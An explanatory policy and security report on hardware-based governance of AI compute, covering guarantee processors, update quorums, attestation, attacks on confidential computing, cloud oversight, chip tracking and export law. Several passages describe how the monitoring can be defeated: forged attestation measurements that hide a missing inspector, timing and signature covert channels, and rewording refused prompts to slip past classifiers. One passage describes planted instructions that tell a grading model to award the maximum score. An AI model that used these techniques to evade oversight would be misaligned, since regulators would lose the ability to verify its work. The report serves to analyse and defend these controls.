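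Secret tests are riskier. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues describe evaluations in which the test's author encrypts the test so that only the guarantee processor can decrypt it, and the developer does the same with the model. The processor releases only a result such as pass or fail. This stops the developer from training the model to pass the test, but the developer can't check what the result depends on. The developer can still limit how much the results reveal by limiting the number of tests, since a hundred one-bit results can reveal at most a hundred bits, whatever is in the tests.

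That bound holds only if an outsider can observe nothing but the result. The time an inspector takes to answer can also carry information, a problem that EnGarde leaves to future work. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, each verdict can carry ten extra bits, or 1.25 megabytes over a million verdicts. The inspector can prevent this by always answering after the same delay, which has to be long enough for its slowest check. The signature on a verdict could also carry information, since some signature schemes include a random number that a dishonest signer could choose so that it encodes a message. Schemes that don't use a random number avoid this.

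Customers can also detect false refusals by rerunning a job on their own copy of the inspector and comparing the verdicts, provided the rules always give the same verdict on the same job. The channel is far too narrow to carry a large model but wide enough to carry a key, so the inspector could keep its keys in a separate component that decrypts traffic and never runs the rules. A malicious rule could then reach only the decrypted content, though short secrets in it, such as a password or a diagnosis in a prompt, would still be at risk.

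### Designs that anyone can check

All of these limits assume that the inspector is what its maker claims it is. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that outsiders can audit it. Adapting security chips that companies already sell would be quicker, but in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect such chips to fall short, because companies design them for lower-stakes uses and rush them to market, and buyers usually can't judge how secure they are. They see more promise in non-profit, open-source chip design projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, though these have little money.

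A published design can still contain a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose having designers from countries that distrust one another justify every choice, so that a choice without a good reason stands out. They think the tamper-proof enclosure needs this most. Experts can check existing firmware and chip logic mathematically, but physical defences are much harder to check that way.

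Reproducible firmware lets a chip's owner check that the inspector is running the published code. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. The owner can then compile the inspector's firmware, hash it, and compare the hash with the one in the inspector's attestation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could compile each update themselves. But a matching hash can't show that the chip's circuits match the published design. For that, the flexHEG proposal relies on monitoring the supply chain, including through random inspections.

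Attestation still depends on trusting the chip maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, customers have to trust that AMD put no backdoors in the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, wrote security firmware without exploitable flaws, and issues genuine certificates.

### Two manufacturers checking each other

Countries that distrust each other's chips could use both. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which everything passes through two processors with the same specification, one from each of two rival blocs. If the outputs differ, the device locks down. A backdoor in one processor can't change a verdict or hide data in the verdict, because the other processor wouldn't produce the same output. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

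This protects the verdict better than it protects the customer's secrets. Both processors read the plaintext, and a compromised one might leak it by a route other than the official output. The enclosure would have to prevent such leaks, and both blocs would have to trust it and the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think a rise in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% would be tolerable.

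Either bloc could also shut down the other's accelerators by deliberately making its own processor disagree. With three manufacturers, the device could follow the majority and keep working even if one processor were faulty or hostile. But then any two manufacturers could together decide the verdict.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want a design that the other couldn't defeat. They reject this for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that designed the processor could plant flaws that let it restrict its rival's accelerators.

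### Who may change the rules

A firmware update can change an inspector's rules even if the inspector passed every audit at installation. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if at least k of n authorised parties have signed it. A harmful update therefore needs k parties to agree, and any n − k + 1 parties can block an update by refusing to sign. With seven parties and a threshold of five, for example, any three can block an update. Raising the threshold to seven would let any single party block every update, including an urgent security fix.

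Petrie and Aarne add that different kinds of update could need different signatories, and that an update could alter the rules for approving later updates. Letting updates alter these rules is dangerous, because five parties who agreed once could permanently lower the threshold to three. The designers could prevent updates from changing the threshold, but then it could not be adjusted if one of the seven parties collapsed or left.

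A veto also protects owners less if their chips stop working without updates. Petrie and colleagues consider making each chip shut off unless it installs an update about every three months, so that chips don't keep running with old rules or known flaws. To keep a chip working, its owner would have to accept whatever the quorum had approved. To limit the quorum's power, they propose that every chip always accept one minimal set of rules as a permanent fallback. These rules might restrict only how many chips can work together.

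Under the fallback, the chips in a cluster would confirm one another's identities and check that their combined speed was below a threshold. They could exchange data with the outside world only very slowly on average, although the limit might apply over several days so that an owner could still load a dataset quickly at the start. No inspector would need to read the work, so the customer would also keep its secrets. The fallback would protect small users from a hostile quorum, but large developers would still depend on the quorum's good behaviour, because training a frontier model takes far more chips than the fallback allows.

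It also creates a security problem. Many devices refuse firmware older than the version they last ran, so that an attacker can't bring back a version with known flaws. Fallback firmware would have to be an exception, and if somebody found a flaw in it, every chip would go on accepting it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers ran code on outdated firmware in AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP and extracted the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys, using software alone.

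### The owner's right to review reports

Petrie and colleagues also rule out any "phoning home" without the device owner's permission and review. The chips could even run without an outside connection, with staff bringing in firmware updates and licence keys and taking out signed statements.

That would make it very hard to leak a whole model. It would do less to stop leaks through verdicts, because an owner can't tell by looking at a refusal whether it also encodes part of a key. Review also lets the owner withhold an unfavorable report, so the rule-setter would have to treat a missing report as a failed one.

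In a rented cloud, the cloud company owns the device. If only the owner reviews reports, the cloud company sees the verdicts on the customer's work, and the customer has no say in their release. The safeguard is therefore most useful to a developer with its own data centre. A cloud version would also have to give the customer the right to review reports.

### Surveillance and rules that widen

Petrie and colleagues devote an appendix to the fear of government surveillance. They point out that the mechanisms would go into powerful data-centre chips, not personal devices, so they would be of limited use for controlling ordinary political activity. The mechanisms alone would not let a government spy on a chip. They concede that the technology could, in principle, make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but argue that a determined government could get much the same result by selling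 powerful chips only to licensed cloud companies and ordering those companies to watch their customers.

Besides the quorum and the fallback, they propose legal or even constitutional limits on the rules. They also suggest a gentler alternative to forced updates, in which up-to-date chips would not work with outdated ones, though they doubt this would be enough incentive to update. If governments come to treat AI like nuclear technology, the authors expect them to monitor it somehow, and think automatic local checks would preserve privacy and freedom better than physical inspections and extensive reporting.

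The appendix deals separately with abuse by third parties. A guarantee processor has extensive access to the accelerator, so it gives hackers another target. The authors would keep it as simple as possible, test it thoroughly, and use updates to fix flaws found later. They also expect some security benefits. The enclosure would block many physical attacks that work on today's accelerators, and the processor could refuse to release a model's weights except in encrypted form, which would make theft by insiders harder.

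Inspecting data-centre accelerators rather than personal devices is less reassuring than it sounds, because these accelerators run chatbots, and a general-purpose inspector that can read prompts can read people's private conversations. An inspector first used to enforce a cap on training could later be used to enforce a rule about what people may ask.

Critics raised a similar objection to scanning on users' devices. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers and privacy groups warned that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple promised to refuse, and planned to include an image only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it, which is a small quorum. Apple abandoned the scanning plan in 2022.

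A quorum prevents one member from widening the rules alone, but it doesn't help if all the members want wider rules, and governments that agree on little else might agree on more surveillance. The flexHEG proposal already covers a wide range of uses. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the same hardware could stop a developer from deploying a model until it had shared test results with a regulator, or could guarantee that the developer would share the finished weights with other states or with investors.

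The paper presents flexibility as a main advantage, because nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years. But a processor that can apply any future rule to plaintext can also apply a bad one. A device that could only count chips would be much less useful to a regulator, but also much harder to turn into a surveillance tool.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Most of these safeguards rely on attestation to show which firmware and rules are in use. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors, often with cheap equipment and brief access to the server.

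KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had defeated both companies' protections with an attack called Battering RAM, which uses a module costing less than €50. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes it together with WireTap, a separate attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and puts the hardware cost at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

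The WireTap researchers then extended their work to the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) needed only $159 in parts. Two further attacks on AMD processors, the extraction of the root secret through old firmware and *Mior* (XCA, 2026), needed no equipment.

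| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Secrecy of Intel SGX enclaves; AMD SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX on older servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX attestation; signing keys inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel TDX secrecy and attestation; AMD SEV-SNP memory protection |
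| Root secret extraction (2026) | None | The secret behind attestation on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors |
| Mior (2026) | None | AMD SEV-SNP secrecy and attestation |

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that still had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With those keys, it could sign a report for any machine, protected or not. It also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as its own, and passed the check while running GPU work without protection. It didn't need to extract a key from the GPU, because the forged CPU report made the borrowed GPU report look local.

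In DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues changed the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled so that it passed attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that they also copied a victim's memory in plaintext and left no sign of tampering. The memory copying worked only in TDX's default mode, but they could still forge the measurement in its stronger optional mode.

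A forged measurement is about the worst possible failure for an inspector inside the customer's virtual machine, because a developer could run a machine without the inspector and present the measurement of one that had it. The developer could get around a list of approved programs in the same way. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get access to the server through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, or a government order, but a developer that owns the server already has access.

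### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its earlier position on physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans for mitigations. Nvidia acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

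AMD sometimes releases fixes for physical attacks, even ones it considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for one such attack. The memory attacks are harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. When Intel moved SGX from personal computers to servers, it gave up some protection to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a real fix requires new hardware.

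The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its building, but attestation doesn't show which building the machine is in. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and that none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

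*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that the customer also check a statement, signed by the cloud company, that the machine is in one of the company's data centres. *TEE Anchor* would have organisations vouch for particular machines. Either proposal could help a cloud customer, but neither helps a regulator much when an AI developer owns the data centre, since a statement that the machine is in the developer's own building only confirms that the developer has physical access to it.

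### An inspector that holds many customers' keys

In one of the TEE.fail experiments, Chuang and colleagues attacked a single node of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and obtained the master key for the whole network. Every node that validates transactions keeps that same key in an enclave. If an inspection service also used one master key for all its devices, a single technician with a few hundred dollars' worth of parts might expose every customer in every data centre.

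A gate that holds only the session keys for its own accelerator would expose much less if compromised. The attacker could alter one customer's work and read that customer's traffic until the session ended, along with any traffic recorded earlier in the session. Any device that reads plaintext creates some exposure, but its designers can decide how many customers a single compromise affects.

Someone who stole the inspector's signing key could forge "admit" verdicts, which would harm the rule-setter more than the customers. If each device had its own key, the rule-setter could revoke a stolen one without shutting down the other devices, but only after someone noticed the theft.

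The flexHEG enclosure is meant to wipe the keys before an intruder can reach them. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 worked on ordinary servers without such an enclosure. They are good evidence against keeping an inspector's keys in an ordinary confidential virtual machine when someone hostile controls the building, but they aren't evidence that the flexHEG enclosure would fail. Petrie and Aarne list even a tamper-evident enclosure as future work.

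### A domestic regulator or two rival states

Besides relying on hardware, a domestic regulator can fine a company, question its staff and appoint an auditor, and a customer whose secrets leak can go to court. Petrie and Aarne think cloud companies could serve as trusted intermediaries within a country. Ansari suggests starting with the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips where providers are cooperative, but warns that the counters are the weakest option against an adversary. The H100 disables those counters in confidential mode, so even this option would need new firmware from Nvidia.

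Rival states have no common court, and perhaps no third party that both would trust to inspect their AI programmes. Each would expect the other to exploit anything that leaked. Attestation adds to the problem because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to rely on its rival's companies for evidence that the inspector kept Chinese secrets. The inspection devices that the United States relied on would in turn sit in buildings that China controls.

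| Ground for trust | Domestic regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | One independent reviewer may be enough | Experts from each side review it, and perhaps design it together |
| Attestation | Companies under the same legal system may hold the root keys | One side's companies hold the root keys |
| Control of updates | Courts can strike down a rule that goes too far | Both sides must sign, so either can block a change |
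| Physical protection | Seals, inspections and fines | An enclosure that a state's laboratories can't open undetected |

Aarne and Petrie propose an international body to agree on a standard design, oversee production, and keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would search for secret facilities and attempts to evade the rules, much as they do with nuclear weapons. This plan requires a lot of cooperation from states that don't trust each other. Ansari also finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is the least mature.

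## How do chip makers, cloud providers and governments handle the conflict now?

Chip makers, cloud providers and governments mostly avoid the conflict. The newest American rules and bills deal with where AI chips are and who uses them, which a regulator can check without decrypting anything. Cloud companies can still count the chips and hours a customer uses in confidential mode. Some AI companies promise that even their own staff can't read users' prompts, so any misuse check in those services has to run on the user's device or in the sealed environment with the model.

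### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud companies as inspectors. Governments already make banks verify their customers' identities and airlines turn away passengers who break security rules. The paper proposes that cloud companies similarly protect AI models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify certain facts about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules.

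Heim and colleagues argued that a cloud provider could work out what type of job a customer was running, and how much computation it used, mostly from information it already had. The provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as the type of training data or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. They hoped confidential computing would eventually let customers prove those details without revealing anything else.

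Ansari lists what providers already record for billing and maintenance: the type of accelerator, the hours used, the connections between chips, power draw and network traffic. One proposal Ansari cites would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. An H100 at full speed does about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes at least 14 million chip-hours. A customer with 10,000 H100s would reach half that figure after 29 days. Chips run below full speed in practice, so a warning set at that point would come before the customer had done half the work.

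Confidential mode leaves this kind of accounting intact:

| Information | Ordinary server | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payments | Yes | Yes |
| Number of chips and hours used | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw and network traffic | Yes | Yes |
| How busy each chip's compute engines and memory are | Often | Only if the customer's software reports it |
| Code, data and weights | Anyone who controls the host could read them, though contracts usually forbid it | No |

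The fourth row shows a real loss for inspectors. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power use, network traffic and readings of how busy the chips were.

Little has come of the proposal that providers should verify workloads. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 began to implement the record-keeping part by requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the UK and the US all relied on developers' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical way to check them.

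Even a willing provider sees only its own customers, and a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre. Heim and colleagues would count a developer with its own data centre as a provider, so that it couldn't escape the rules by calling the work internal, but such a developer would be reporting on itself.

### Misuse checks when staff can't read the prompts

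A company that runs an ordinary chatbot has its users' prompts in plaintext on its servers. It can screen them with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, and have staff read the conversations the classifier flags. Confidential inference is meant to stop staff from reading these conversations.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It publishes the server software for researchers to examine, and a phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running a published version. Meta announced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp in 2025, using confidential virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Google had an outside security company, NCC Group, review its Private AI Compute.

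Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message). Anthropic and Pattern Labs only outlined a design.

These companies have explained their privacy protections in more detail than their misuse checks. Their designs also limit what these checks can do. A classifier inside the sealed environment can read the prompt and the answer and refuse a request, but it can't send the conversation to a human reviewer without breaking the company's privacy promise to users. Apple and Meta also try to keep their servers from learning who sent a request, so a user whose request is refused may be able to reword it and try again. Spotting someone who spreads a dangerous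 project over many harmless-looking questions would be harder still, because the classifier would need to remember earlier requests and link them to one person.

These services are the nearest thing in commercial use to an inspector inside the trust boundary. They suggest that users will accept software that reads their plaintext if it runs in a sealed environment and outsiders can check which version is running. But an outsider who checks the version may not know what the software will refuse. If the classifier is a secret model, its hash shows only that the company hasn't changed it. Publishing the classifier would let researchers test it properly, but would also help people who want to evade it.

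An organization that is allowed to read the data can check it before it enters the sealed environment. In Bicakci's design for judging grant applications, the agency can read the applications because applicants submitted them to it. Software outside the sealed environment removes hidden text from each application and looks for instructions aimed at the model, such as an order to award the maximum score. It records its findings in a report that goes to the auditor along with the model's answer.

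Neither arrangement covers customers who rent a GPU in confidential mode to run their own model, because they choose the software and can leave out the check.

### Nvidia's refusal of back doors

In August 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia argued that either would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities.

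The company cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Government agencies held each chip's key in two parts, which they could combine to listen in. Researchers found flaws in the design, few people bought it, and the government dropped the plan. The comparison fits an admission processor that holds session keys well, since both designs give a third party the means to decrypt.

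Nvidia's objection to back doors applies less well to an inspector that has a public design and outputs only a verdict. Nvidia objected in particular to "secret" back doors, and the flexHEG designers want everyone to be able to examine the device and its rules. However, flexHEG could also block work or disable an accelerator, and Nvidia's refusal of kill switches would seem to cover those functions no matter how open the design was.

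Nvidia also distinguished controls built into hardware from optional software that the owner manages, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. It soon offered roughly similar software for its GPUs.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports, and to whom

Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that lets owners of data-centre GPUs monitor them across many sites. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it confirmed that the data could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the service "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", and added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

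Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service was optional until 30 November 2026, when the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, that its software is open source, and that it uses cryptography to verify each GPU's integrity.

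A small program on the customer's servers collects data on each GPU's health, integrity and inventory, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The service estimates each GPU's location from this data and the time messages take to travel.

Travel time gives a firm upper limit on distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a GPU a random number and gets a signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the GPU is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A GPU in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds, and its owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. The owner could cheat by extracting the GPU's signing key and giving it to a computer in Singapore, so the method works only if the key stays secret inside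 the chip.

Nvidia runs the service, so the company can presumably see the readings. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the tool verifies the identity and location of products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. It is unclear whether the bureau receives the data continuously or only during audits.

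Nothing in these accounts suggests that Fleet Intelligence reads kernels, prompts or weights, but the health data it collects could still reveal something about the workload. GPU health data normally includes power draw and temperature, both of which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to detect training. Nvidia hasn't said that it analyses the data this way, but the service could become a workload monitor without decrypting anything.

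Confidential mode also complicates the new requirement, because the driver that reads a GPU's sensors then runs inside the customer's virtual machine. A neocloud that rents out such machines would have to either get each customer to run the program or check the GPUs itself between customers.

The change also weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025, because Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds, though it still isn't a hardware back door or a kill switch.

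### What American and European law requires

On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large numbers of restricted chips abroad. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Martin reports that the rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

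A cloud company must know who its customers are and who owns them to comply with the remote-access rule. This requirement revives part of what Heim and colleagues proposed, but its purpose is to keep chips from China rather than to make AI safer.

Congress is considering further measures. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes four bills that lawmakers were promoting in November. They appear below with the main measures already in place.

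| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main information it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | How much computation a developer used in training |
| US controls on chip exports | In force | The buyer, the destination and sometimes the purpose |
| BIS rule on remote access | Issued in November 2026 | Who is renting the chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Before Congress | Who is renting the chips |
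| Chip Security Act | Before Congress | Where the chips are |
| AI Overwatch Act | Before Congress | Which chips companies want to export |
| Match Act | Before Congress | Who buys and maintains chipmaking equipment |

None of these measures appears to require anyone to read a workload as it runs. The EU's act comes closest in one respect, because it lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The act doesn't give the Commission a monitoring device in the data centre.

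A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites BIS guidance that several American export control requirements depend on what a person knows about the end use and the end user. A cloud company that can't see a customer's work knows less about its purpose, so confidential mode could make violations easier to deny. But under the export regulations, a company that deliberately avoids learning something can count as knowing it. A provider that ignored obvious warning signs about a customer would still be at risk, even if it couldn't decrypt the customer's data.

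The Chip Security Act is the bill most relevant to hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that its draft would allow chips to be tracked through data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. Under the strictest option, a GPU would have to signal its location when it came online. As introduced in May 2025, the bill also required the Commerce Department to study additional security mechanisms for chips. The location requirement doesn't involve checking workloads, but the study could lead to a requirement that does.

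### The argument over tracking chips

Supporters of tracking point to the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat both demanded tighter control at the hearing, and Scott complained that companies were using third countries and remote access to get around the rules (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

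Supporters also say that the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement the bill's measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the account. But Nvidia's service now estimates the locations of GPUs, which is strong evidence that the basic idea can work.

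The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's warning about hackers also applies here, since any mechanism that a chip must respond to gives attackers another target. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to keep chip restrictions out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

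Other objections concern cost and fairness. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales for a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and put customers who had already passed background checks through another layer of compliance. Rudometkin still supports extra safeguards against smugglers and says the company will adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helps customers get approval.

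The value of tracking depends partly on what happens when a chip stops reporting. A smuggler can disconnect a GPU from the internet or remove the monitoring program. The regulator then knows that the chip is missing and can investigate the company that bought it, but doesn't know where the chip went. Disabling a missing chip would require something like the licences that O'Gara and colleagues propose, and Nvidia would probably call that a kill switch.

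Nvidia has also tried an approach that involves no technology in the chip. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that the company told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. This requirement gives Nvidia some information about who the providers' customers are, but not about what they run.

The bills gained momentum in November 2026 after reports of Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang says Nvidia didn't sell restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. Supporters hope to attach chip measures to the defence bill, because President Trump would find it hard to veto. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,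 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. None of the chip bills had become law by 3 December, when *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) quoted an advocate of AI regulation who put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%.

### China's objections

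Chinese officials have objected to chip tracking. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The agency referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It asked Nvidia for supporting documents but published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that there was one and published its statement against kill switches the following week.

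The accusation about the H20 is weak because it lacks evidence, but the worry behind it is more reasonable. American lawmakers were openly proposing to use Nvidia's chips to enforce American rules, and a Chinese buyer can't inspect the closed firmware to rule out a hidden feature.

Nvidia's later conduct gives Chinese officials a better example than the one they had in 2025. Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia introduced it, but within a year the company required some foreign customers to use it and was using it to support US government audits. Nvidia did this openly, under heavy pressure from Congress, and the tool reports far less than an admission processor could. Still, a Chinese official asked to accept an American-made inspector that reads plaintext and sends out only a verdict could reasonably ask whether it would report more a year later.
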